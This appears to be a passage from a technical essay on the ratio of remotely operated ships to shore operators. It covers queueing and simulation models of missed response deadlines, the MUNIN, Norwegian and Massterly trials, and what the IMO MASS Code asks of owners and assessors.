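The third assumption is that an intervention is usually over before another ship needs help. With ten ships in open sea, the chance that at least one of the other nine asks during a 20-minute intervention is

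1 − e^(−9 × 20/480) = 31%

With three coastal ships, there is a 63% chance that while the supervisor is helping one, one of the other two will need help. The assumption that ships need help one at a time is therefore doubtful even for the open-sea fleet, and false near the coast.

It also fails in open sea when one job is exceptionally long. During a 200-minute emergency, three of the other nine ships will need help on average. If the operator can't leave the emergency, the first of them may wait for hours.

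The models also treat interaction time and neglect time as separate quantities, but bad conditions can lengthen the first and shorten the second together. Suppose a gale halves the neglect time in open sea to 240 minutes. The load from ten ships rises from 0.4 to 0.77. If the gale instead doubles the interaction time to 40 minutes, the load is also 0.77. If it does both, the load is 10 × 40/280 = 1.43, and one operator can't keep up. An owner who measured the two times on different days and combined their averages would miss this overload.

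### Waits that cost more than time

The models were built for machines that mostly stand idle while they wait. A ship does not, but good automation can bring it closer to that case. In the scheme by Rødseth and colleagues, the automation keeps steering until the deadline expires and the fallback begins. With the countdown display that Porathe proposes, the automation always carries out its own plan when the time runs out. In one example, the countdown shows 36 seconds until the ship turns to avoid another that has failed to give way. The ship therefore still responds if the operator is late or the link is broken.

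Waiting for help may only delay a ship, or it may endanger it, depending on the ship's automatic response and where it happens. The *Viking Sky*'s engines shut down automatically because of low oil pressure while the ship was close to a rocky coast in a storm. The shutdown protected the engines but put nearly 1,400 people at risk. Porathe argues that it would have been better to run the engines for another 30 to 40 minutes, if possible, even if that ruined them.

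The fallback can also create new requests. Waymo's waiting cars added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded. A ship that stops in a narrow channel may force the one behind it to stop too, and then both need the operator. In the queueing model, a waiting ship neither sends nor causes further requests.

Remote inland navigation raises the same problem. MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands, concludes in a safety assessment that total loss of the data link remains a critical risk. Unless a vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track, a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse. Estimates of how many vessels one person ashore can supervise therefore don't yet apply to vessels without such a fallback.

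### Counting missed deadlines

An owner can repair much of this by replacing the limit on average load with a limit on how often help comes too late. A request misses its deadline when

W + A > T_DL

W is the time from a ship's request until an operator turns to that ship, including any time before anyone notices the request. A is the time from then to the first useful action, and T_DL is the response deadline. The owner looks for the largest fleet that keeps the probability that W + A exceeds T_DL below a chosen target.

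Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) apply a similar criterion to driverless cars in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. They calculate how many remote workers a support centre needs to keep the chance of exceeding its capacity below a small target when jobs arrive in batches. In their main example, when it is unclear what lies ahead, a car sends its current state to the centre and requests help. A simulation uses that state to generate several possible futures, which go to a pool of remote workers, so one request creates many jobs at once.

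One test of capacity is whether any operator is free when a batch of requests arrives. A stricter test is whether enough operators are free to handle the whole batch at once. The tests are equivalent for single requests but can give opposite results for a batch. If a gale produces five requests at a centre where two of the six operators are busy, the centre passes the first test but fails the second, because four operators are free and one ship has to wait.

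Some ships don't need to meet the stricter test, because their requests can wait. The number of operators needed depends heavily on how long they can wait, which isn't included in the average load. If five ships need help at the same time, each job takes 20 minutes and every job must start within 10, one operator can help only one ship, so five operators are needed. If the jobs can start within an hour, one operator can help four ships, starting at 0, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, so two operators are enough for all five.

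Ten ships with a mean load of 0.69 and 20-minute jobs send about 18,200 requests a year, so even a limit of one missed deadline in a thousand allows about 18 a year. The owner should probably set separate targets for different types of request, since a late answer matters more in a crossing encounter than for a question about a chart.

### Building the simulation

No simple formula gives this probability for a real fleet, because the request rate keeps changing. At time t it is

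λ(t) = Σ 1/NT_i(t)

NT_i(t) is the neglect time of ship i in its present conditions, and the sum covers the ships that are neither waiting nor receiving attention. With ten ships in open sea, a request comes every 48 minutes on average, but the interval falls to just over seven minutes when five of them are near the coast. The queue may take hours to settle after such a change, and the peak may end before it does, so the long-run waits in the earlier table are only a guide.

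A simulation can follow these changes minute by minute. It needs the following inputs:

| Input | Where the owner can get it |
|---|---|
| Each ship's timetable and usual delays | Sailing schedules and tracking records of past voyages |
| Neglect time for each voyage phase, traffic level and type of weather | Trials and logs |
| Every recorded intervention length, by type of request | Logs |
| Time to first useful action | Trials, including some with two events at once |
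| Response deadline for each type of request | Engineering calculations and logged alerts |
| Events that affect several ships, with their frequency and duration | Weather records, link failures and past software faults |
| Shifts, breaks and the order in which operators take requests | The centre's own rules |

The program then works as follows:

1. Draw a delay for each ship and work out where it will be at every minute of the year.
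2. Draw the weather and the shared faults for the same year, preferably by replaying real weather records, so that neighbouring ships get the same gale.
3. At each minute, look up each ship's neglect time. A ship that is not waiting or receiving attention asks for help with probability 1 − e^(−1/NT), which is about 2.5% near the coast and 0.2% in open sea.
4. If a shared event begins, decide which of the affected ships also ask for help, and when.
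5. Give each new request a type, and draw its deadline, its duration and the time to first useful action from the records for that type and that weather.
6. Send any free operator to the request with the least time left, or follow whatever rule the centre really uses.
7. If the first useful action comes after the deadline, record a miss and carry out the ship's fallback. If the ship stops in a channel, create requests from the ships behind it.
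8. When an intervention ends, return the ship to step 3.
9. Repeat the year many times, then add a ship and start again.

Steps 4 and 7 produce clusters in different ways. Daw and colleagues distinguish bursts with an outside cause from bursts in which each event makes another more likely. A gale is an outside cause, while a ship that blocks a channel sets off further events. A simulation that includes only one kind of burst will probably underestimate the peaks.

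The main output is the share of requests that miss their deadline, calculated separately for each request type and voyage phase. The program should also report the number of misses a year, the longest waits and the largest number of misses in a single event. The last figure matters because the yearly total can look acceptable even when one event was disastrous. If a software fault makes ten ships need help at once, and a lone operator has to start on each within 10 minutes, the operator will miss nine deadlines in one night. That is only half of the 18 misses allowed a year.

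The program's builder can test it on a case with a known answer before trusting it. With three ships that stay near the coast, exponential times and no shared events, the operator should be busy 79% of the time. Requests should wait 16 minutes on average, and about 42% should wait more than 10 minutes.

Rarer misses require more repetitions. An estimate from 100 independent misses has a standard error of about 10%. At one miss per thousand requests, collecting 100 misses takes 100,000 requests, or five and a half simulated years for the fleet of ten. Clustered misses are not independent, so they require far more requests. Running long simulations is easy, but choosing the rate of shared software faults is harder because nobody knows how often a new fleet will suffer them. The owner can only run the program with several plausible rates and see whether the answer changes.

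### Planning around the timetable

A defender of the simple models can reply that ships' arrivals at the coast are predictable. A company knows its schedules days ahead, and tide tables cover years. If five ships are due on one tide, the centre can bring in more operators for those hours. The framework by Rizvanolli and John already builds staff schedules from the tasks of a particular voyage, and a cruise company has used it to rework its crews when ships moved to new routes.

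This works well for ports, tides and straits, and it removes most of the error in the ten-ship example. The owner could also spread out the arrivals, but that gets expensive when a port admits ships only at high water. With one ship per tide, the fifth would arrive about 50 hours after the first, so an extra operator for one shift is almost certainly cheaper.

But the timetable covers only the company's own ships. It doesn't show when a fishing boat will turn, and forecasts of other ships' movements may be less reliable than they look. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found that letting the same vessels appear in both training and test data lowered the one-hour error of the two absolute-position models by 23–30%. A centre that planned its staffing around such forecasts would be overconfident about ships that weren't in the training data. Gales can be predicted a few days ahead at most, and software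 faults hardly at all, so to deal with them the centre needs people on call or ships that can cope alone for longer.

### Slowing down or stopping

Operators also have more time to respond to a ship than to a car. Most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre, which Rødseth and colleagues give as a reason why human supervision is more practical at sea than on the road. A ship four miles from a shoal reaches it in 20 minutes at 12 knots, or 40 minutes at 6 knots. If the operator is busy with one ship, the automation on a second could slow that ship down to give the operator more time.

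Slowing one ship briefly in this way is probably the best defence of the simple models, but it doesn't work as a general rule. Suppose all ten ships go at half speed near the coast, and their neglect time there doubles to 80 minutes. Each ship now spends 18% of its time near the coast instead of 10%, so more of them are there together. The worst peaks are lower, since five coastal ships create a load of 1.2 instead of 1.87. But the operator is overloaded, with a load above 1, for 9% of the time instead of 7%, and the voyages take 10% longer.

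Slowing down also doesn't slow the other vessel in an encounter, and a ship that must hold its course and speed under the collision regulations can't slow down whenever its operator is busy. In strong wind, a slow ship may become hard to steer. Stopping is even riskier in a channel or off a lee shore, where the wind would push the ship towards land, and a ship with an engine fault may be unable to choose where it stops.

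### Separate limits for each voyage phase

A final reply is that the number of ships per operator need not stay the same for the whole voyage. MUNIN's planners already varied it with the waters, and Porathe says the number "must remain dynamic", changing with traffic, weather, the state of the ships and the operator's experience and workload. A centre could allow each operator ten ships in open sea and two near the coast, and transfer ships between operators as conditions change.

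Setting a separate limit for each phase removes the error of averaging over the whole voyage, and for long ocean passages that may be all an owner needs. The ships are far apart, most days are uneventful, and a late answer usually does little harm. The limits are less convincing near the coast, because each is still an average over its phase. Two coastal ships keep an operator busy only 60% of the time, yet a fifth of their requests wait more than 10 minutes.

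Transfers also require another operator who can take the ships. MUNIN's final design assumed some 100 ships, with six operators in each of three control rooms. If the invented fleet had 100 ships, an average of ten would be near the coast. Five coastal operators could supervise 15 ships, at three each. If the ships' positions are independent of one another, more than 15 will be near the coast about 4% of the time.

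If the same 100 ships travel in twenty groups of five, perhaps because each group serves one port, and the ships in a group all need help together, the average number needing help at once is still ten, but it exceeds 15 about 13% of the time. A large centre can absorb requests that overlap by chance, but it helps much less when they have a common cause. A gale across the whole North Sea, for example, could leave no operator free to help another.

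## Testing the estimate with operators and on working ships

A correctly calculated simulation of a remote operations centre can still be wrong, because operators may notice alerts later than they did in the timing trials, or take longer to understand a ship's situation when they are supervising several. The owner can find this out only by having operators supervise several ships and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

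### Writing down the predictions first

The owner should start with single-ship trials, which have no queue, so every delay comes from noticing a request or working out what to do about it. The times from these trials go into the model, which then predicts results for two, three and four ships. Fitting the model to the three-ship results instead would produce a good match, but that match wouldn't test the model's predictions. The owner should write the predictions down before the multi-ship trials, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards.

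The models give the predictions below for the invented fleet near the coast. The queueing model predicts the late starts. A start is late if it comes more than 10 minutes after the request, which is the limit in the crossing encounter.

| Coastal ships | Requests in a 12-hour shift | Late starts in a shift | Allowed by NT/IT + 1? | Allowed by the 70% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
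| 2 | 22 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 28 | 12 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 33 | 21 | No | No |

A trial with three ships is the most informative because the models give different results for that number. The simple formula implies that one operator can just manage three ships, but the queueing model predicts that 12 of the 28 requests will start late. A single shift should be enough to show which is closer to the truth. Distinguishing the predicted 42% rate of late starts from 35% would take about ten shifts, which should be divided among more than one operator so that the result doesn't mostly reflect one person's performance.

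Each operator should supervise every number of ships being tested, in an order that varies from person to person. If everyone began with one ship and ended with four, they would have the most practice when the work was hardest, and supervising four ships would look easier than it is.

### Making requests overlap on purpose

With two ships in open sea, only one request in 25 arrives while the operator is busy with the other ship. Waiting for these overlaps to happen by chance would take weeks, so it is better to schedule them. If a job on ship A takes 20 minutes and a request arrives from ship B 5 minutes after the job begins, B's request will wait 15 minutes if the operator finishes A first. Varying the gap between the requests gives a predicted wait for each gap.

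Errors in these predictions can help explain how operators divide their attention. In the crossing encounter, the operator gave the order to turn after four minutes and then mostly watched. Some operators would use that time to deal with ship B, so B would wait less than the model predicts. The experimenter would then have to check whether anyone noticed when the fishing boat near ship A began to move. If B waits longer than predicted, the operator probably missed the alert or took time to switch from A to B.

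A trial also needs alerts that call for no action and problems that raise no alert. Zhang and colleagues describe scoring the responses with signal detection theory, which sorts them into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Counting only misses would favour an operator who took control at every alert. That operator would miss nothing on the first ship but have little time left for the others.

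Overlapping requests are much more common in such a trial than at sea, so the owner has to weight the results. Suppose operators miss the deadline for 0.2% of the requests that arrive when they are free, and for 30% of those that arrive when they are busy. With three ships in open sea, 8% of requests find the operator busy, so the overall miss rate is

0.92 × 0.2% + 0.08 × 30% ≈ 2.6%

A trial without overlapping requests would have reported 0.2%.

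### How many requests a trial needs

An owner needs 299 requests without a missed deadline to be 95% confident that operators miss fewer than 1% of deadlines. With one miss, the owner needs 473 requests, and with three misses, 773.

The model can show in advance that some trials aren't worth running. If every request in open sea had to be started within 10 minutes, an operator with only two ships would start 2.4% of them late and would almost certainly fail. If every request could wait an hour, an operator with three ships would start about 0.45% of them late, which is within the target.

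Even then, a good centre can easily fail the test. A centre with a true miss rate of 0.45% has only about a 26% chance of getting through 299 requests without a miss. A trial of 773 requests that allows up to three misses raises its chance of passing to about 55%. The owner has to choose the length of the trial beforehand, because adding requests after each miss until the figures look acceptable invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

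Three ships in open sea send a request about every 2 hours and 45 minutes, so collecting 299 requests would take roughly 70 twelve-hour shifts. A sensible compromise is to measure most responses over a few busy days in a simulator, and run some full-length quiet shifts to measure how much more slowly people respond.

Requests that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests. If 300 requests came from 60 simulated gales that each affected five ships, they would be worth closer to 60 independent requests than 300.

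### MUNIN's test of six ships

No published trial with ships comes close to these numbers. The best-known trial, MUNIN's, took the planners' figure of six ships as its main hypothesis. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes three rounds of simulator sessions, two in Warnemünde, Germany, and one at Chalmers University in Sweden. The operator sat at six screens. Each ship had a dashboard of nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag showing whether anything was wrong.

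The sessions in Warnemünde dealt with one event on one ship at a time, such as another vessel failing to give way or an engine developing a fault. The operator did not always work alone. In the engine scenarios, an engineer analysed the fault and a captain made the final decision.

The researchers added the Chalmers sessions during the project to find out whether an operator could handle two events at once. Each of the six scenarios had several alerts, on either one ship or two, with yellow flags, red flags or both. The operator also had to deal with radio calls and other routine work.

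| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Letting the boarding team off and starting autonomous operation | Not rejected |
| Supervising six ships when two events happen at once | "Inconclusive", provisionally not rejected |
| Taking sudden control to avoid a ship about four nautical miles away | Not rejected |
| Solving an engine fault and changing the voyage plan | Not rejected |
| Preparing a ship for a boarding team to take over | Not rejected |
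| Steering precisely from shore with a support system | Rejected |

A result of "not rejected" is weak evidence unless the trial could have led to a rejection. For the two-event test, MacKinnon and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor a response time that would have counted as failure. They planned to analyse how each session unfolded over time, but the findings they report come mainly from a questionnaire, and they attribute the inconclusive result to limited data analysis. Participants rated their own awareness of the situation on ten scales and scored concentration highest. They generally coped well with parallel tasks, though these demanded more attention. The researchers remained confident that one operator could safely monitor six ships but warned that more complex events might overload an operator.

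The simple formula could not have failed this test, because it has no term for two ships that need help at the same time. With MUNIN's ten-minute visits, it gives a limit of exactly six ships. To test that limit, the researchers would have needed to run six ships for several hours and see whether any went more than an hour without a visit. A queueing model predicts that the second ship waits until the operator has finished with the first, which the researchers could have checked. Such waits would be routine in the invented fleet, where they would affect one in five requests from six open-sea ships.

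The takeover at four miles is easier to interpret. At 12 knots each, two ships that far apart would meet in 10 minutes head-on, or in about 14 if their courses crossed at right angles. The result suggests that a free operator can respond in that time, but it doesn't show what happens if the operator is already busy with another ship.

### Comparing one, three and six ships

An experiment in Norway compared different numbers of vessels directly. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated ferries and deal with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the event and handed over control. In the second, the person had to notice the event and take over. The researchers varied five factors:

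| Factor | Values | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | 1 or 3 | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Background | Navigators or video gamers | Neither group excelled over the other |

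The result for three vessels is hard to explain with either the simple formula or the queueing model. The two events came one after the other, so there was apparently no queue. If interaction time doesn't depend on the number of ships, performance should have been the same with three vessels as with one, but it was worse. The most likely reason is that people with more ships to watch notice a problem later or take longer to understand it. Cummings and Mitchell's correction for lost awareness allows for this kind of delay, which was much larger than the queueing delay in their drone experiment.

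But an owner also needs to know how much worse. A fall in successful interventions from 99% to 98% might be tolerable, while a fall to 70% would not. The dataset Veitch published with the experiment contains raw performance and reaction times, so other researchers can compare the two groups in more detail, but it is too small to establish a low miss rate. Five factors with two values each make 32 combinations, so each participant probably had a different one, which means about 16 people supervised three vessels. They would have handled 32 events between them. Even if they handled all of them correctly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 9%.

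The time limits were also very short. Supervising three vessels might make much less difference when requests allow 10 minutes, so the experiment is worth repeating with longer limits.

Arholm compared supervision of one, three and six vessels in the first version of MARIN's shore control centre. Arholm split the 13 participants, all men with some navigation experience, into three groups, one for each number of vessels. The same scenario always came first, so that participants would come to trust the automation. Three of the four scenarios contained a deliberate incident. Participants with three or six vessels felt less aware of the situation and more heavily loaded than those with one. Arholm concluded that the interface failed to support more than one vessel.

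On MUNIN's timetable, one ship takes a sixth of the operator's time, three take half and six take all of it. The simple formula therefore predicts that workload will rise with each ship, but that up to six ships will get adequate attention. The higher workload fits this prediction. The lower awareness with only three ships doesn't fit, but it describes how aware people felt, and people who feel less aware do not necessarily respond late. A trial has to find late responses or ships that pass too close to refute the claim that one person can supervise six ships. With four or five people in a group, one unusually slow person could decide the result.

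Arholm blamed the interface for the poor result, and MacKinnon and colleagues suspected that unfinished software had held their operators back. Both may be right, but the interface could also account for a good result, so a successful trial supports a ratio only for the equipment used in it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review that current interfaces are barely adequate for monitoring even one uncrewed vessel. If so, improving the display may be a better use of money than running a larger trial with the existing one.

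A 2025 study by Christensen and colleagues is useful mainly for its method. During a sea trial, five participants on shore monitored a research vessel when something went wrong and took control if necessary. The researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. This is a good way to find design faults, but five successful takeovers would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

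*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of automated road vehicles at road works, is closer to the kind of test needed for ships. It measured how well remote operators handled parallel requests from several vehicles, and how this depended on the way they gave commands. It also cites an earlier question about how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle fully occupies one operator. With N vehicles, the answer could be as many as N − 1. A maritime trial could copy the design by giving operators the same overlapping requests on two different displays.

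### Massterly's one, two and three ships

Working ships can provide evidence that a simulator can't. Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a remote operations centre in Horten, Norway. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and moved to two per operator in October. In February 2026 it finished internal testing and began a trial with three. The Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), the notice for a June talk, lists the same three steps and no later one.

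The Chief-to-Shore project moves the chief engineer ashore. According to Kongsberg Maritime, this person monitors and controls the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery on three electric ships, the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the cargo vessels *Marit* and *Therese*. The master and the navigator stay on board during the tests, and nobody ashore has to avoid collisions, so the project does not prove that one person can navigate three ships.

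Machinery is probably the easier job to share between ships, because many faults develop slowly and people on board can go and look. During the first shift with three vessels, Kenneth Vestly, the technician at the desk, worked with the bridge teams by radio. He told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work", which would not be possible with a crewless ship.

The saving in staff is also smaller than "three ships per operator" suggests. Kongsberg reports that *Yara Birkeland* started with a crew of five, now has three and will have two once the technician moves ashore. Skipsrevyen, a Norwegian shipping magazine, reports that each of the three vessels has a crew of three and that Massterly hopes to reduce this to two. Replacing one person on each vessel with a single operator ashore would reduce the number on duty from nine to seven, or about 2.3 people per ship.

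An undated presentation by Massterly outlines a plan for fully autonomous ships. The automation would act as lookout and helmsman, an operator ashore as officer of the watch, and a supervisor as master. Its diagram shows three operators under one supervisor. Massterly also planned to move 15 people to the centre, including six masters and four navigators. An assessor would need to know how many of them are on duty at once before calculating any ratio.

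The Massterly vessels would also be a good place to test navigation, because their crews could keep the ships safe. While the crew stays in control, an operator ashore could respond to each request as if no one were aboard, and the centre could log when the operator would have given the first useful order. If three ships sent requests as often as the invented fleet does near the coast, one desk would collect 300 requests in about 11 shifts. The operator must not hear what the crew has decided, because that would let the operator copy the decision instead of assessing the situation.

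The most useful figure from the real trial would be how long the other two vessels wait while the technician helps one. Kongsberg Maritime describes a display that always shows all three vessels together, and a "high attention mode" for a vessel that needs help. If a second vessel raises an alert during that mode, the time from the alert until the technician turns to that vessel is the wait that the models are meant to predict.

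In projects elsewhere, the number of ships can easily be mistaken for the number each operator supervises. Kongsberg Maritime also announced a pilot in which an operator ashore controls dynamic positioning, a system that holds a vessel in place with its thrusters. The operator works at a centre belonging to another company, Remota. The first phase involves two vessels, but one person doesn't necessarily control both at once. According to IMO, Japan has run trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. That is two vessels per centre, but these figures don't show how many each operator supervised.

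### What regulators ask for

None of these projects provides a number of ships per operator that other owners can copy. The MASS Code doesn't set one either, and only calls for the number to be justified. IMO clearly expects some operators to supervise several ships. A desk that shows alerts from more than one ship should group them by ship and allow the alerts for selected ships to be passed to another desk.

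Two other provisions make a high ratio harder to justify. In an emergency, "dedicated human operators, including the master," should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over. An owner who assigns six ships to one person therefore has to show who will take over the other five if one has an emergency. A person who is master of several ships also needs a substitute.

The Code also states that operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation without risk to the task. Read literally, this would prevent one operator from supervising two ships, because both might need attention at once. The provisions for shared desks suggest that IMO did not intend such a limit. A cautious flag state could still cite the sentence to demand a reserve operator, which seems reasonable.

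IMO wants the same level of safety as on a conventional ship but does not specify what share of missed deadlines is acceptable, so the owner has to propose a figure and defend it. Comparing that figure with a conventional ship's is difficult because nobody routinely records how often an officer on an ordinary bridge acts too late when no accident follows.

Under the Code, the owner submits a test plan for approval, and operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. Simulation can be part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests. This suggests testing the ratio of ships to operators both in a simulator and at sea. The simulator can produce hundreds of overlapping emergencies that would be dangerous to stage at sea, and a smaller number of trials with real ships can show whether people respond as quickly as they did in the simulator.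 A provisional certificate lets a ship and its centre start work during testing, for a limited period and in a limited area.

The record attached to a centre's certificate has a section for operational limits, including those related to geography, people and the number of control stations. A flag state could use this section to set a separate limit for each voyage phase.

Centres should keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Thirty days of data is enough to investigate an accident but not to establish a miss rate, because one ship in open sea would send only about 86 requests in that time.

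The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the Code as a framework for cargo ships with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more. Many uncrewed survey and patrol boats are below this limit, but IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, gave the Chief-to-Shore concept preliminary approval. Kongsberg Maritime committed to following DNV's guidelines for autonomous and remotely operated ships before full approval. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversee the tests together. Their approval covers one job on three named vessels, so it doesn't establish a general ratio of ships to supervisors.

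Better evidence may come from the experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. IMO planned to develop a framework for this phase at its meeting in December 2026. Several delegations asked for standardised reports and data. One warned that there was too little experience with remote operations centres to decide whether they should count as an extension of the bridge. If the standard form included the number of ships per operator, the number of requests and the number of missed deadlines, regulators could combine the results of many small centres to study rare events, on which no single owner is likely to collect enough data.

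### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who has to judge a claim such as "one operator can supervise six ships" can begin with these questions:

1. Who counts as an operator? The answer should include supervisors, engineers, relief staff and anyone still on board.
2. What does this person do for each ship? Watching machinery, answering requests and steering by hand are different jobs, and a ratio for one doesn't apply to another.
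3. Where are the ships? The owner should give a number for each voyage phase and explain what happens when several ships reach the coast on the same tide.
4. Where do the neglect and interaction times come from? The owner should say how many ships each operator had in those trials, and whether interaction time includes watching the ship afterwards.
5. How long can each type of request wait, and how does the owner know? The owner should show the slowest responses as well as the average.
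6. How many requests did the trial include, and how many missed their deadline? "No misses" in 30 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.
7. How many of those requests arrived while the operator was busy with another ship? If none did, the trial tested one ship at a time, however many were on the screen.
8. What result would have led the owner to reject the ratio? The owner should have written this down before the trial.
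9. Who takes the other ships during an emergency? The assessor should ask for names on the staff schedule and check how many ships those people already have.
10. What does each ship do if nobody answers? The owner should have tested this with several ships at once, including a failure of the link to all of them.
11. Which changes would require a new trial? New software, a different display, a busier route or less experienced operators could each make the old result invalid.

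Few owners will have good answers to all of these questions yet. An owner who can't answer the ones about overlapping requests and emergencies has no basis for giving an operator a second ship unless another qualified person is free to take it over. If the only gap is too few logged requests, the owner could start with two ships in waters that are easy to navigate, keep a reserve operator on duty, and apply for a third ship once the log has enough requests.
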